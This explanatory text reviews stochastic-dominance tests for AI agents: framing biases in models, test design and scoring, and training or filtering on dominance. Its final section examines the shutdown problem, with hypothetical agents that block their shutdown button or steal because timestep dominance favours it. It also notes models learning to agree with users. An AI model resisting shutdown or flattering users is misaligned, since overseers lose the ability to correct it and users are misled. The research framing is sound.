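*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that agents whose reasoning gives them this degree of resistance could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard models. A company that runs simple agents at scale may therefore prefer the cheaper, more suggestible ones.

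### An early warning from budget questions

Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was sensitive to wording. Their budget questions first stated how many units of each asset one point could buy, then restated the same prices as the number of points one unit cost. With the second wording, the average consistency score for risky assets fell from 0.998 to 0.901, on a scale where 1 means that a single utility function can explain all 25 purchases. When they replaced the free choice of amounts with a list of 11 options, the score fell to 0.843. Both changes also made people less consistent, but the drops were smaller.

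The new wording also almost eliminated GPT-3.5's response to prices. The correlation between an asset's relative price and the relative amount GPT-3.5 bought went from −0.98 to −0.05. GPT-3.5 could have made many dominated purchases, in which it bought more of the costlier asset, but it could also have bought equal amounts of both, which doesn't violate dominance.

### Possible causes

One plausible cause is that models imitate people. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's currency experiment, 17% of the simulated agents chose a sure 5 units over a lottery worth 10 when the 5 units were in the currency that people supposedly favoured, but not when they were in the other currency. This is the most direct evidence that a change in presentation can lead a model to make a dominated choice. The share of agents showing this bias was 37.5% when the sure amount was 10 and the bias involved no loss.

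Yechiam and Tarabeih also told models how people in an invented experiment had responded to bets on a coin toss. The models became warier of losses if the people had been wary, and the effect didn't differ significantly between an experiment with 43 participants and one with 10,583. In another test, GPT-4o read the abstract of a real paper before choosing. It gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains when the paper reported strong aversion to losses, and 1.04 times when it reported almost none. This may be partly due to the prompt's instruction to answer using only the information provided. The experiments show that models copy behaviour described in a prompt. They may plausibly copy behaviour described in their training data too, but the experiments don't prove this.

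Models may also have memorised textbook problems along with the usual human answers. Chandramouli and Gernand raise this possibility for their outbreak scenario, which closely follows a famous question. Memorising exact questions can't fully explain the models' choices, because Payne wrote new stories and Ge and colleagues changed the numbers. A model could still recognise the type of problem, as o3 apparently did in one of Payne's mathematical versions.

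Training on human feedback is another possible explanation. Bini and colleagues suggest that it helps explain the trend towards human-like preferences in their study. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Telling models to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility reduced their biases only modestly. Cherep and colleagues (2025) suggest that feedback may also teach models to agree with users, which would explain why they accept poor suggestions.

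Buchanan and Foster found that all but one of their open models preferred whichever option came first. Models can develop this preference without copying it from people. Position can't explain the gap between choices under the "saved" and "die" wordings, however, because Chandramouli and Gernand randomised whether the safe option was A or B.

Unfamiliar formats may also affect models' choices. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 defaulted to common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the prices appeared in a less usual form. If so, rewriting a question in a standard form should help. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found that restating the probabilities in this way reduced how often gain and loss wordings led to different advice, from 34.2% to 6.7%.

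## How can a dominance test be built into an evaluation of an AI agent?

A dominance test gives an AI system choices in which one option dominates another, and counts how often the system picks the dominated one. A program can write the choices and grade the answers without human judges. The evaluator's main work is deciding how to lay out the options, because people who almost never pick the dominated option in one layout pick it most of the time in another.

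### Creating the pairs

The evaluator first has to state a goal that ranks every possible outcome and put it in the agent's instructions. An example is "Earlier delivery is better, and nothing else matters." An instruction like "Find a good supplier" is too vague, because the agent may reasonably care about something the grader ignores. The test items must also meet the conditions described earlier, such as agreed probabilities and no unlisted consequences.

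A program can then create each pair in four steps:

1. Draw a random parent lottery made of whole tickets, for example 20 tickets with a prize on each.
2. Copy it and raise the prizes on a few tickets to get the better option.
3. Copy it again and lower the prizes on a few tickets to get the worse option.
4. Merge tickets with the same prize, then check the result.

The check compares two lotteries' chances of reaching each prize level. To use one list of prizes for both lotteries, the program assigns probability zero to any prize that a lottery lacks, following the definition in *A Random Rule Model* (2026).

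Some pairs should follow Birnbaum's recipe, since it is known to mislead people. *Additional details for Birnbaum and Navarrete Paper* gives its general form:

- The better lottery pays x with probability p − q, x⁺ with probability q, and y with probability 1 − p.
- The worse lottery pays x with probability p, y⁻ with probability r, and y with probability 1 − p − r.

Here x < x⁺ < y⁻ < y. The averages differ by q(x⁺ − x) + r(y − y⁻), so the evaluator can set the cost of a mistake in advance. This cost is 40 pence for G+ and G−. Using new numbers also makes it less likely that a model has seen the pair in its training data.

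Having a language model write the items is riskier. For *STEER*, a broad benchmark of economic rationality, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write the questions, and human checkers judged 98.54% of a sample valid. That is good enough for most purposes, but if 1.5% of the items are faulty, the evaluator can't tell an agent that never violates dominance from one that does so 1% of the time. A language model can still write the story around the numbers if a program then checks that the numbers are unchanged.

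Each pair should appear in several layouts with the same prizes and probabilities:

| Layout | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Split | Both options as lists with matching branches |
| Merged | Equal prizes combined, so the branches no longer match |
| Many branches | All 20 tickets of each option, in shuffled order |
| History | 20 past results for each option, and a statement that the next result is a random draw from them |
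| Agent task | The same facts in several files, among irrelevant ones |

If an agent chooses well in the split layout and badly in the merged one, it understands the goal but doesn't do the comparison. If it fails only in the agent task, it probably has trouble finding or combining the facts.

### Ruling out shortcuts

An agent that always takes the first option will be right about half the time if the better option comes first in half the items. Showing every pair in both orders reveals this habit. Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving a product from the bottom row of the page to the top affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices as much as cutting the product's price by more than half. The size of this effect is an extrapolation, since most prices in the experiment changed much less, but the model clearly favored the top row.

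Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain data file instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

Picking the option with the higher average is a shortcut that is harder to catch. The dominating option always has the higher average, so an agent that uses this rule passes every ordinary item. To detect it, the evaluator needs pairs that look like ordinary items but in which the option with the higher average is the wrong answer.

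Suppose we raise the top prize of G− by 10 pence, to £96.10. Its average is now £87.39, still below the £87.70 of G+, but neither lottery dominates the other, because only the altered one can pay more than £96. Someone who simply wants more money could reasonably choose either.

Now suppose the agent is told that the client must pay a £96.10 fee tonight and has no use for a smaller sum or for any money left over. The only thing that matters is whether the client has enough for the fee. The altered lottery gives an 85% chance of having enough and G+ gives no chance, so the altered lottery dominates. An agent that still picks G+ is choosing by average payout and ignoring the client's goal.

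An agent that has learned to avoid the more attractive list will also score well on recipe pairs, so the evaluator can include pairs in which the more attractive list is better. For example, if the £14 prize in G+ becomes £90, the new lottery has two large prizes and dominates G+.

### An agent chooses a supplier

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, built simulated business tasks in which an agent uses some software tools to look things up and others to act. A dominance test can use the same arrangement. Suppose an agent must order a spare part from one of two suppliers. The user wants it as early as possible and cares about nothing else. The agent can open four files:

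- The quotes show the same part, price (£4,000) and warranty from both suppliers.
- A stock report gives a 90% chance that Supplier A has the part in stock, and an 85% chance for Supplier B.
- A set of emails explains what happens otherwise. Half of Supplier A's out-of-stock orders come from a regional depot and half from the factory. A third of Supplier B's come from a sister branch and two-thirds from the factory.
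- A timetable gives delivery times of 2 days from stock, 4 from the sister branch, 15 from the depot and 20 from the factory.

The agent cannot find out today's stock before it orders, so it has to multiply probabilities to compare the suppliers. For example, Supplier B's chance of a 4-day delivery is 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05.

| Part arrives within | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.90 | 0.85 |
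| 4 days | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 15 days | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20 days | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Supplier A dominates Supplier B. Its average delivery time is 3.55 days, compared with 3.90 for Supplier B, so ordering from Supplier B delays delivery by about eight hours on average. An agent that skims the emails may think Supplier B is safer, because its backup can arrive in 4 days and Supplier A's takes at least 15.

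The grader records a violation if the agent orders from Supplier B, regardless of when the part arrives. It also logs which files the agent opens and what it writes. Suppose the evaluator runs 200 versions with different numbers, and the agent chooses the dominated supplier in 24. The log might show that in 15 of these the agent never opened the stock report, in seven it made an arithmetic mistake, and in two it worked out the right table but ordered from the wrong supplier.

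All 24 orders are bad for the customer, but only the last two clearly violate dominance. In the first 15, the agent chose without knowing the probabilities, and its choice may have been reasonable given what it had read. The evaluator should report both figures.

Fish and colleagues give models a separate competency score, which measures whether a model can do a task when it has a single clear objective. The equivalent here is to ask another copy of the agent just to fill in the table above. This has to happen in a separate session, because the agent being tested would learn from the question how to make the choice.

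### Scoring mistakes

The basic score is the violation rate, the share of items on which the agent picks a dominated option. Refusals and unreadable answers should be counted separately, since leaving them out could make an agent that declines the hard items look better than it is.

Birnbaum and Navarrete excluded four people who failed more than two of the 12 simplest choices. Someone guessing would pass that check only 2% of the time. The exclusion made sense because they wanted to know how attentive people choose. An evaluator of an AI agent should keep the careless answers, because they will affect the agent's user.

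To separate slips from stable preferences, the evaluator can show each pair at least twice, as in the true-and-error model. Suppose an agent sees 300 pairs, each once in either order, with these invented results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Better option both times | 276 |
| Worse option only when it came first | 15 |
| Worse option only when it came second | 3 |
| Worse option both times | 6 |

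The agent violated dominance in 30 of 600 answers, or 5%. Of these violations, 15 come from pairs where it chose the worse option only when that option came first, and 3 from pairs where it did so only when that option came second, so position seems to be a large part of the problem. The other 12 come from six pairs where it chose the worse option in both orders, and these need a different explanation. If all mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, the 18 single failures would imply an error rate of about 3.1%, and we would expect only 0.3 double failures.

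Some pairs may be harder, with a slip rate closer to 50%. Another 20 runs on each of the six pairs would help distinguish guessing from a stable preference. An agent that picks the worse option in 19 of 20 runs has a stable preference for it, at least in that layout, while one that does so in 11 of 20 is probably guessing. The repeats must allow the answer to vary, because a model set to give its most likely answer every time will usually repeat itself, which makes a near-tie look like a firm preference.

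The violation rate counts a loss of 40 pence the same as a loss of £40, so the evaluator should also report the average loss. If the agent makes the same mistake consistently, the evaluator can also make the worse option gradually worse until the agent switches. If the agent gives up G− as soon as the top prize in G− falls from £96 to £95, the layout has little effect on its choice. The problem is serious if the agent still prefers G− when that prize is £80.

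### How many items are enough

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing each item, and the items are independent. Its chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If an agent commits no violations in 300 independent items, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is just under 1%. With no violations, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of items. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items, and 5% takes 59. Three violations in 300 items would raise the limit to about 2.6%.

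Repeats of one pair do not count as independent. If an evaluator presents 30 pairs ten times each and the agent always makes the same choice on a given pair, the 300 answers provide only as much evidence as 30. With no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is then 9.5%. The effective number of independent answers may lie between 30 and 300, but when there are no violations the data can't show where. The safe choice is to count each pair once, however often the agent saw it. An agent may also pass or fail all the pairs from one template together, so the evaluator needs several templates as well as new numbers.

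Exact duplicate answers add no information, and they are easy to create by accident. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) ran every question with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. One seed appears twice in their published list, so about a tenth of their 60,000 answers are probably duplicates.

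The limit also applies only to the mix of items in the test. If 290 of 300 items are split pairs and ten are merged, a perfect score still leaves an upper limit of 26% on the error rate for merged items. The evaluator should therefore report results for each layout separately. Raman and colleagues score a model by its worst subject area as well as its average, and a dominance test could do the same with layouts.

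### Scoring several choices together

A grader can detect some mistakes only by combining several choices. Suppose an agent must order two parts for a machine that can't start until both arrive. Each part can come from a north or a south warehouse. A strike will close one warehouse, with each equally likely, and the agent can't find out which. The open warehouse delivers in 2 days and the closed one in 10.

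| Orders | Machine starts if the strike is in the north | Machine starts if the strike is in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the north | day 10 | day 2 |
| Both from the south | day 2 | day 10 |
| One from each | day 10 | day 10 |

For either part alone, the two warehouses give the same chances, so neither choice is a mistake. But ordering one part from each guarantees a start on day 10, while ordering both from the same warehouse gives an even chance of day 2. An agent that spreads its orders to reduce risk, which is often sensible, therefore chooses a statewise dominated option.

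To score such a task, the grader lists every available combination, works out its final outcome in each state, and checks whether any combination dominates the one the agent chose. The rule for combining results depends on the goal. Here the later arrival date matters, so adding the delivery times would be wrong. Ten two-way choices give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. If later choices can depend on earlier results, there may be too many plans to list, but the grader can still search for one that dominates the agent's plan. Finding one proves a violation, though the search may miss one that exists.

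The whole set counts as one item, with at most one violation. If the agent learned about the second part only after ordering the first, its only mistake was placing the second order with the other warehouse. A version that lists the combinations with their starting dates, like the one Rabin and Weizsäcker gave people, would show whether the agent fails because it considers each order separately.

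### When the probabilities come from samples

A real purchasing agent would more often have a log of past deliveries than a list of probabilities. One supplier's log can dominate another's by chance, even when neither supplier is faster. Suppose two suppliers have the same continuous distribution of delivery times, and the agent sees n past deliveries from each. The chance that one log dominates the other is 2/(n + 1), or about 9.5% with 20 deliveries each.

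A log can also hide real dominance. If Supplier A delivers within 2 days with probability 0.90 and Supplier B with probability 0.85, then in logs of 20 deliveries each, Supplier A will have fewer deliveries within 2 days than Supplier B about 23% of the time. An agent that then chooses Supplier B has made a reasonable inference from misleading evidence. The history layout avoids this problem by stating that the next result is a random draw from the log, which makes the log the lottery.

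If the log is only a sample, the evaluator needs a statistical test to decide which pairs to grade. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, provide several. They start from a *violation ratio*, which measures how far X is from dominating Y. Let Q_X(t) be the outcome at percentile t of X. Then

violation ratio = ∫ [Q_Y(t) − Q_X(t)]₊² dt / ∫ [Q_Y(t) − Q_X(t)]² dt

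The plus sign means that the top integral counts only the percentiles where Y is ahead. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. X *almost dominates* Y if the ratio is no higher than a chosen threshold. Nitsure and colleagues try thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4.

The ratio is only an estimate when it is calculated from samples. The researchers use the bootstrap, drawing 1,000 new samples from the data to see how much the estimate varies by chance. They conclude that X almost dominates Y only if the ratio is far enough below the threshold that chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing many options makes a false positive more likely, so they also make each test stricter. Twelve options form 66 pairs, so an overall error allowance of 5% leaves less than 0.1% for each pair.

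Almost dominance is useful for ranking, but it is a poor basis for calling a choice a mistake. In the look-alike pair, G+ pays £2 more on one of the 20 tickets, £6 more on another, and 10 pence less on the other 17 where the lotteries differ. The squared shortfalls add up to 0.17 and all the squared differences to 40.17, a ratio of about 0.004. G+ therefore almost dominates the altered lottery at any of the thresholds, but the client who needs £96.10 should still choose the altered lottery.

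Nitsure and colleagues also offer a test without a threshold, which ranks each option by its average violation ratio against all the others. This test is unsuitable for grading a choice between two options, because it picks whichever has a ratio below one half, even when neither comes close to dominating. Their theory for the threshold tests assumes continuous outcomes within a fixed range, so applying those tests to delivery times in whole days would need extra care.

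These methods were developed to compare language models by the quality of their output, such as how toxic their text is over 200,000 completions per model. Second-order dominance was preferred because it gives more weight to rare, very bad results. The methods don't test the models' own choices, so a model could rank first for avoiding toxic text and still choose dominated lotteries.

### What other consistency tests assume

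STEER covers 64 elements of economic rationality, but its list for single-agent choices doesn't include stochastic dominance. Dominated options appear only in its questions about games, where a strategy is dominated if another does better whatever the opponents do. The correct answers for single-agent choices follow expected utility theory, and some assume that the agent is risk-neutral. A cautious agent that takes a certain £50 over a coin toss for £110 would lose marks on the questions that assume risk neutrality. A dominance test doesn't require expected utility or any particular attitude to risk.

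Tests of transitivity don't require specifying a goal, so an agent that consistently preferred less money could pass. But they need an account of how preferences produce variable answers, and Song and colleagues use two. Under *weak stochastic transitivity*, an agent that chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time must also choose A over C at least half the time. Under the *mixture model*, the agent draws a consistent ranking at random for each answer, so the rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of choosing B over C, minus the rate of choosing A over C, can't exceed 1.

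| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | passes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | passes | fails |

So the same answers can pass by one standard and fail by the other. A dominance test can identify a single answer as wrong without any such model.

Song and colleagues found strong evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 comparisons, ten of them under the mixture model. Their gambles may also contain an accidental dominance test. As printed, one of the five sets includes a 12/24 chance of $4.50 and an 11/24 chance of $4.00, which is worse in both probability and payoff. In two other pairs from the set, one gamble also dominates the other. The numbers look like a misprint, but if the models were given these gambles, their answers would be worth scoring for dominance.

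Random-utility tests extend the mixture model to larger menus. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each choose 2,000 times from each of 8,807 menus of Apple Watches, which took about 17.6 million answers per model. Neither model's choices fitted any fixed mixture of rankings, and GPT-6 Luna's were further from a fit. The test assumes that the mixture stays the same from menu to menu, and it doesn't identify any particular purchase as wrong. An agent that always bought the most expensive of several identical watches would pass, because its choices fit a single ranking. Chang and colleagues show how to add the requirement that every ranking place a given item above another, which would combine their test with a dominance test.

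*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports violations of a stricter rule, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the rule requires A to beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. An agent that switches between several sensible rankings can break this rule, so a violation isn't necessarily a mistake.

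Consistency checks on forecasts test beliefs instead of choices. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for questions whose correct answers nobody knows. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) developed ten, including a check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The paper measures a failure by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This profit grows smoothly from zero, so tiny discrepancies hardly count.

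Unlike a dominance test, these checks don't require a ranking of outcomes. They assume instead that a model's stated probabilities are its real estimates and that the questions are related exactly as the evaluator thinks. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 for the combined checks, though this may be partly because better models do better at everything. There seems to be no similar evidence yet that a low rate of violations in a dominance test predicts good decisions elsewhere.

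One of the ten checks is close to dominance. If one event implies another, the forecaster shouldn't give the first a higher probability than the second. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check by more than a small margin in 27% of cases based on prediction-market questions and 18% of those based on news articles. An evaluator could turn such a case into a choice between a ticket that pays £100 if Spain wins the next World Cup and one that pays £100 if any European team does. The European ticket statewise dominates, so the evaluator can grade the answer without knowing either probability.

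## Can dominance be used in training or as a filter on decisions?

Developers could train a model to reject dominated options, or remove those options before the model chooses. Both take little work, because a program can find the dominated options in any list of prizes and probabilities. But if the list is wrong or incomplete, either method can lead the model to a worse choice. Researchers have also used dominance to compare whole distributions of scores during training, but this doesn't teach a model to choose between lotteries.

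### Training on dominated pairs

A program that generates test items can also generate any number of training items, each with a correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a pair of lotteries with the right answer and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. The example answers can include the working, such as each lottery's chance of reaching each prize level. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own working and then chooses a lottery. A program assigns a reward of 1 for the dominating lottery and 0 for the dominated one, and training makes the kinds of working that led to a reward of 1 more likely.

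Because the reward depends only on the final choice, a model that always chooses the option with the higher average gets the full reward. Training could therefore make a cautious model risk-neutral, although dominance is supposed to leave attitudes to risk open. To prevent this, the developer can add pairs in which neither option dominates and train the model to keep its original choice rates on them.

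Buchanan and Foster provide evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model handles risk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to value portfolios by the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. The original model's β was about 0.009. They trained one copy towards 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and another towards 0.0045. The two targets can favour different portfolios. With β = 0.0001, a portfolio with an 8% return and a 20% standard deviation scores 7.95, and one with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation scores 11.83. With β = 0.0045, the scores are 5.91 and 4.15, so the safer portfolio wins.

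The table shows results on portfolios the models had not seen in training. Every row except the first is an index with a maximum of 1.

| | Original model | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Equal treatment of identical portfolios | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Stable odds when a dominated third option joins | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
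| Mean-risk dominance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the estimates, but their own standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) put both just outside. The misses are still small, about 13% of the lower target and 1% of the higher.

The experiment didn't train the model to follow first-order dominance. The training sets included pairs in which one portfolio mean-risk dominated the other, but the original model already scored perfectly on these. The target formula can even violate first-order dominance, as mean-variance rules do. With β = 0.0045, a certain return of 10% scores 9.55. Adding a 5% chance of a further 250 percentage points makes the investment better for anyone who wants more money, but lowers its score to 6.86.

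Results from two versions of the 0.0045 model are more encouraging for training consistency. Buchanan and Foster trained the earlier version mainly to match the target odds. For the later one, they added penalties for several inconsistencies, such as changing the odds between two portfolios when a dominated third option became available. The index for stable odds rose from 0.587 to 0.800, but transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, and 5 of 120 tested triples now formed a cycle. A developer who trains a model to avoid one kind of mistake should therefore check whether it makes others more often.

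### Removing dominated options before the choice

A dominance filter works in four steps:

1. Write each option as a list of outcomes with their probabilities.
2. Compare every pair of options by their chances of reaching each outcome level.
3. Remove every option that another option dominates.
4. Let the system choose from the rest.

The order of the comparisons doesn't matter, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C. With a finite list, at least one option always remains. Here is a small example:

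| Option | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | £60 for certain | kept |
| B | £50 or £70, equal chances | kept |
| C | £50 or £60, equal chances | removed, because A and B both dominate it |
| D | £40 or £100, equal chances | kept |

A cautious system can still choose A, and a bold one can still choose D. The filter also prevents C from influencing the choice between the other options. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, dominated options did have such an influence.

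The filter can delete the best option if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the figures for C come from 50 past results, 25 of £50 and 25 of £60, but C really has a 2% chance of paying £10,000 and a 49% chance of paying each smaller sum. There is a 36% chance that 50 independent results would not include the large prize. C's true average is about £254, far above the other options' averages, and none of those options dominates C.

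Missing a rare loss can be worse. Suppose a fifth option, E, paid £70 in each of its 50 past results but has a 2% chance of losing £10,000. E appears to dominate A, B and C, so the filter leaves only D and E. The system can no longer take the safe £60, even if it has read a warning about E.

The filter changes the choice only if the system would otherwise have picked an option that looks dominated, or if the presence of such an option would have changed which of the others it picked. Picking an option that looks dominated may be a mistake, which the filter prevents. But the system may also have picked it based on information that the estimates leave out, and then the filter prevents a good choice.

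A more careful filter removes an option only if another dominates it under every plausible set of probabilities. If a prize hasn't appeared in 50 results, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is still 5.8%, so the filter has to keep C unless the developer knows the largest possible prize. This filter is safer, but it will often remove nothing. The developer could instead show the system the comparison and let it choose a flagged option if it gives a reason.

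Filtering each decision separately can also remove a useful hedge. Suppose a woman holds a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands tails, and can now add a ticket that pays £100 on heads or one that pays £101 on tails. The new tails ticket dominates the heads ticket if we ignore the ticket she already holds. The filter has to compare her final totals, which are a guaranteed £100 if she adds the heads ticket and an even chance of £201 or nothing if she adds the tails ticket.

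### Dominance between distributions of reward

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people chose and one that they rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, scores each response by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. The training aims to raise the chosen response's score above the rejected one's for every prompt.

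Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, compare all the scores together instead. Their method, alignment via optimal transport (AOT), has three steps:

1. Score all the chosen and rejected responses in a batch.
2. Sort each list of scores from lowest to highest.
3. Match scores of the same rank, and penalise the model where the chosen score isn't far enough above the rejected one.

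With n responses of each kind, the total penalty is

loss = (1/n) × sum over i of h(uᵢ − vᵢ)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th lowest chosen and rejected scores, and h gets smaller as the lead grows. If the chosen score is never lower at any rank and is higher at some rank, the chosen scores first-order dominate the rejected ones. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. For numbers on a line and a cost of this shape, matching by rank is the cheapest way, so sorting solves the problem.

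Dominance between the two sets of scores doesn't mean that the model gets every prompt right:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The sorted chosen scores are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and the sorted rejected scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5. The chosen scores dominate, even though the rejected response scores higher on the first prompt. This looser standard lets the method learn from good and bad responses to different prompts. A second version, for paired data, compares the new model's margins between chosen and rejected responses with the original model's margins.

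Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a small open model, on more than 60,000 pairs. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges answers to 805 questions, the model's score rose from 17.1% to 31.3% with the unpaired version of AOT and to 29.9% with the paired one. DPO reached 27.4%, and two other methods reached 27.7% and 24.9%. On school maths problems, the two versions of AOT raised the score from 45.2% to between 51.8% and 53.1%, but the other methods did about as well. None of these tests involved choosing between lotteries, so a model could score higher on them after training with AOT and still choose G−.

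Later work has used the transport method more than it has pursued the dominance goal. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) presents AOT as a relaxation of stochastic dominance, meaning that training penalises violations but doesn't rule them out. *PLOT* (2026) applies optimal transport to individual tokens and measures how far the model's output distribution is from a target distribution. Its training therefore aims to match the target, whereas AOT aims to place one distribution above another.

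Dominance could also act as a constraint in reinforcement learning, which usually maximises average reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, covers both methods that learn the whole distribution of reward and methods that impose constraints. A dominance constraint would require a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) to be at least as likely as the old policy to reach every level of reward:

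P(R_new ≥ x) ≥ P(R_old ≥ x) for every x

This would stop a system from raising its average by accepting rare disasters, but it would also rule out many good changes. Suppose the old policy always earns 10, and the new one earns 20 with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise. The average rises from 10 to 19, but the constraint rejects the new policy because its chance of earning at least 10 falls from 1 to 0.95. Second-order dominance rejects it too, since the expected shortage at a target of 10 rises from 0 to 0.5. As with the filter, the developer must also estimate both distributions from samples, which may miss rare outcomes.

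### Timestep dominance and shutdown

An AI agent may resist shutdown because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposes a different kind of dominance to prevent this in *The Shutdown Problem*. One option *timestep-dominates* another if, for every time at which shutdown might occur, it gives at least as high an average total utility, and a higher one for some time. In Thornley's example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or spend resources on blocking it:

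| | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average total blocks the shutdown button. But leaving the button alone timestep-dominates blocking it, because the agent earns 1 more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley argues that not resisting shutdown always timestep-dominates resisting it, since resistance always takes some resources that the agent could have used for its goal.

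First-order dominance counts the probability of reaching each total. Timestep dominance ignores the probabilities of the shutdown times and compares averages within each time. The two can require opposite choices, as a variation on the example shows:

| | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Shutdown at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 (probability 0.8) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 4 (probability 0.1) |
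| Block the button | 1 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.1) | 4 (probability 0.8) |

Leaving the button alone timestep-dominates blocking, because it earns more at step 3 and the same at the other steps. But if only the total matters, blocking first-order dominates. Blocking gives a 0.9 chance of a total of at least 2, compared with 0.2 for leaving the button alone, and a 0.8 chance of 4, compared with 0.1. Training an agent on both relations would therefore give it contradictory training.

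The conflict disappears if the outcomes include the shutdown time and the agent has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. Neither option then dominates under Russell's repaired definition. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to lack such preferences. Together with some further conditions, this lack of preference implies that the agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down.

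Critics object that gaps in preferences can lead an agent into dominated sequences of choices. An agent with no preference between X and Y, or between X and a slightly better version of Y, might trade the better Y for X and then X for the ordinary Y. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the claim that such agents must do this. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such sequences by making a plan and sticking to it.

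Thornley also accepts that timestep dominance makes agents reckless. Suppose an agent can earn 1 by working or 2 by stealing in its first step, and earns 1 in each later step until shutdown. Stealing makes an early shutdown likely, but it earns 1 more for any given shutdown time, so timestep dominance requires it. Thornley replies that the payoffs are the same for an agent that can either spend 1 to disable its shutdown button or accept a likely shutdown. An agent that considers only its earnings and shutdown times can't refuse to steal without also disabling the button. If the agent steals, people can at least shut it down and retrain it to count stealing as a loss.

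To remove an agent's preferences about when it is shut down, Thornley suggests running it through the same environment several times, erasing its memory between runs, and lowering its reward when it repeats the length of an earlier run. Thornley reports that this worked well for simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a later study by Cullen and colleagues, in which agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. After training, they chose almost evenly between short and long games and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. The study also covers language models, but Thorstad discusses only the grid experiments. Those results concern random choice between lengths, not Thornley's separate proposal to penalise timestep-dominated choices.

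Thorstad objects that this neutrality can make an agent less useful. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long game 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5, while an agent that always extends the game gets 100. The neutral agent still earns a perfect usefulness score, because the study compares its coins with the best possible number for each length. If the user cares only about coins, its behaviour is first-order dominated. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would is weak.

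### Does the training carry over to new tasks?

A model trained on dominated pairs may learn only the format of the items, or a shortcut such as avoiding the list that looks more attractive in Birnbaum's pairs. Training people on the pair they had just seen reduced their violations only modestly, so one method of instruction may not be enough even for familiar items.

The experiments with language models don't settle whether training on dominance helps with other kinds of tasks. Buchanan and Foster tested their trained models on new portfolios but in the same format, so the results don't show how those models would choose an insurance policy. Melnyk and colleagues found gains on tasks outside the training data, such as school maths, but DPO produced similar gains, which suggests that the gains came from training on preferences in general.

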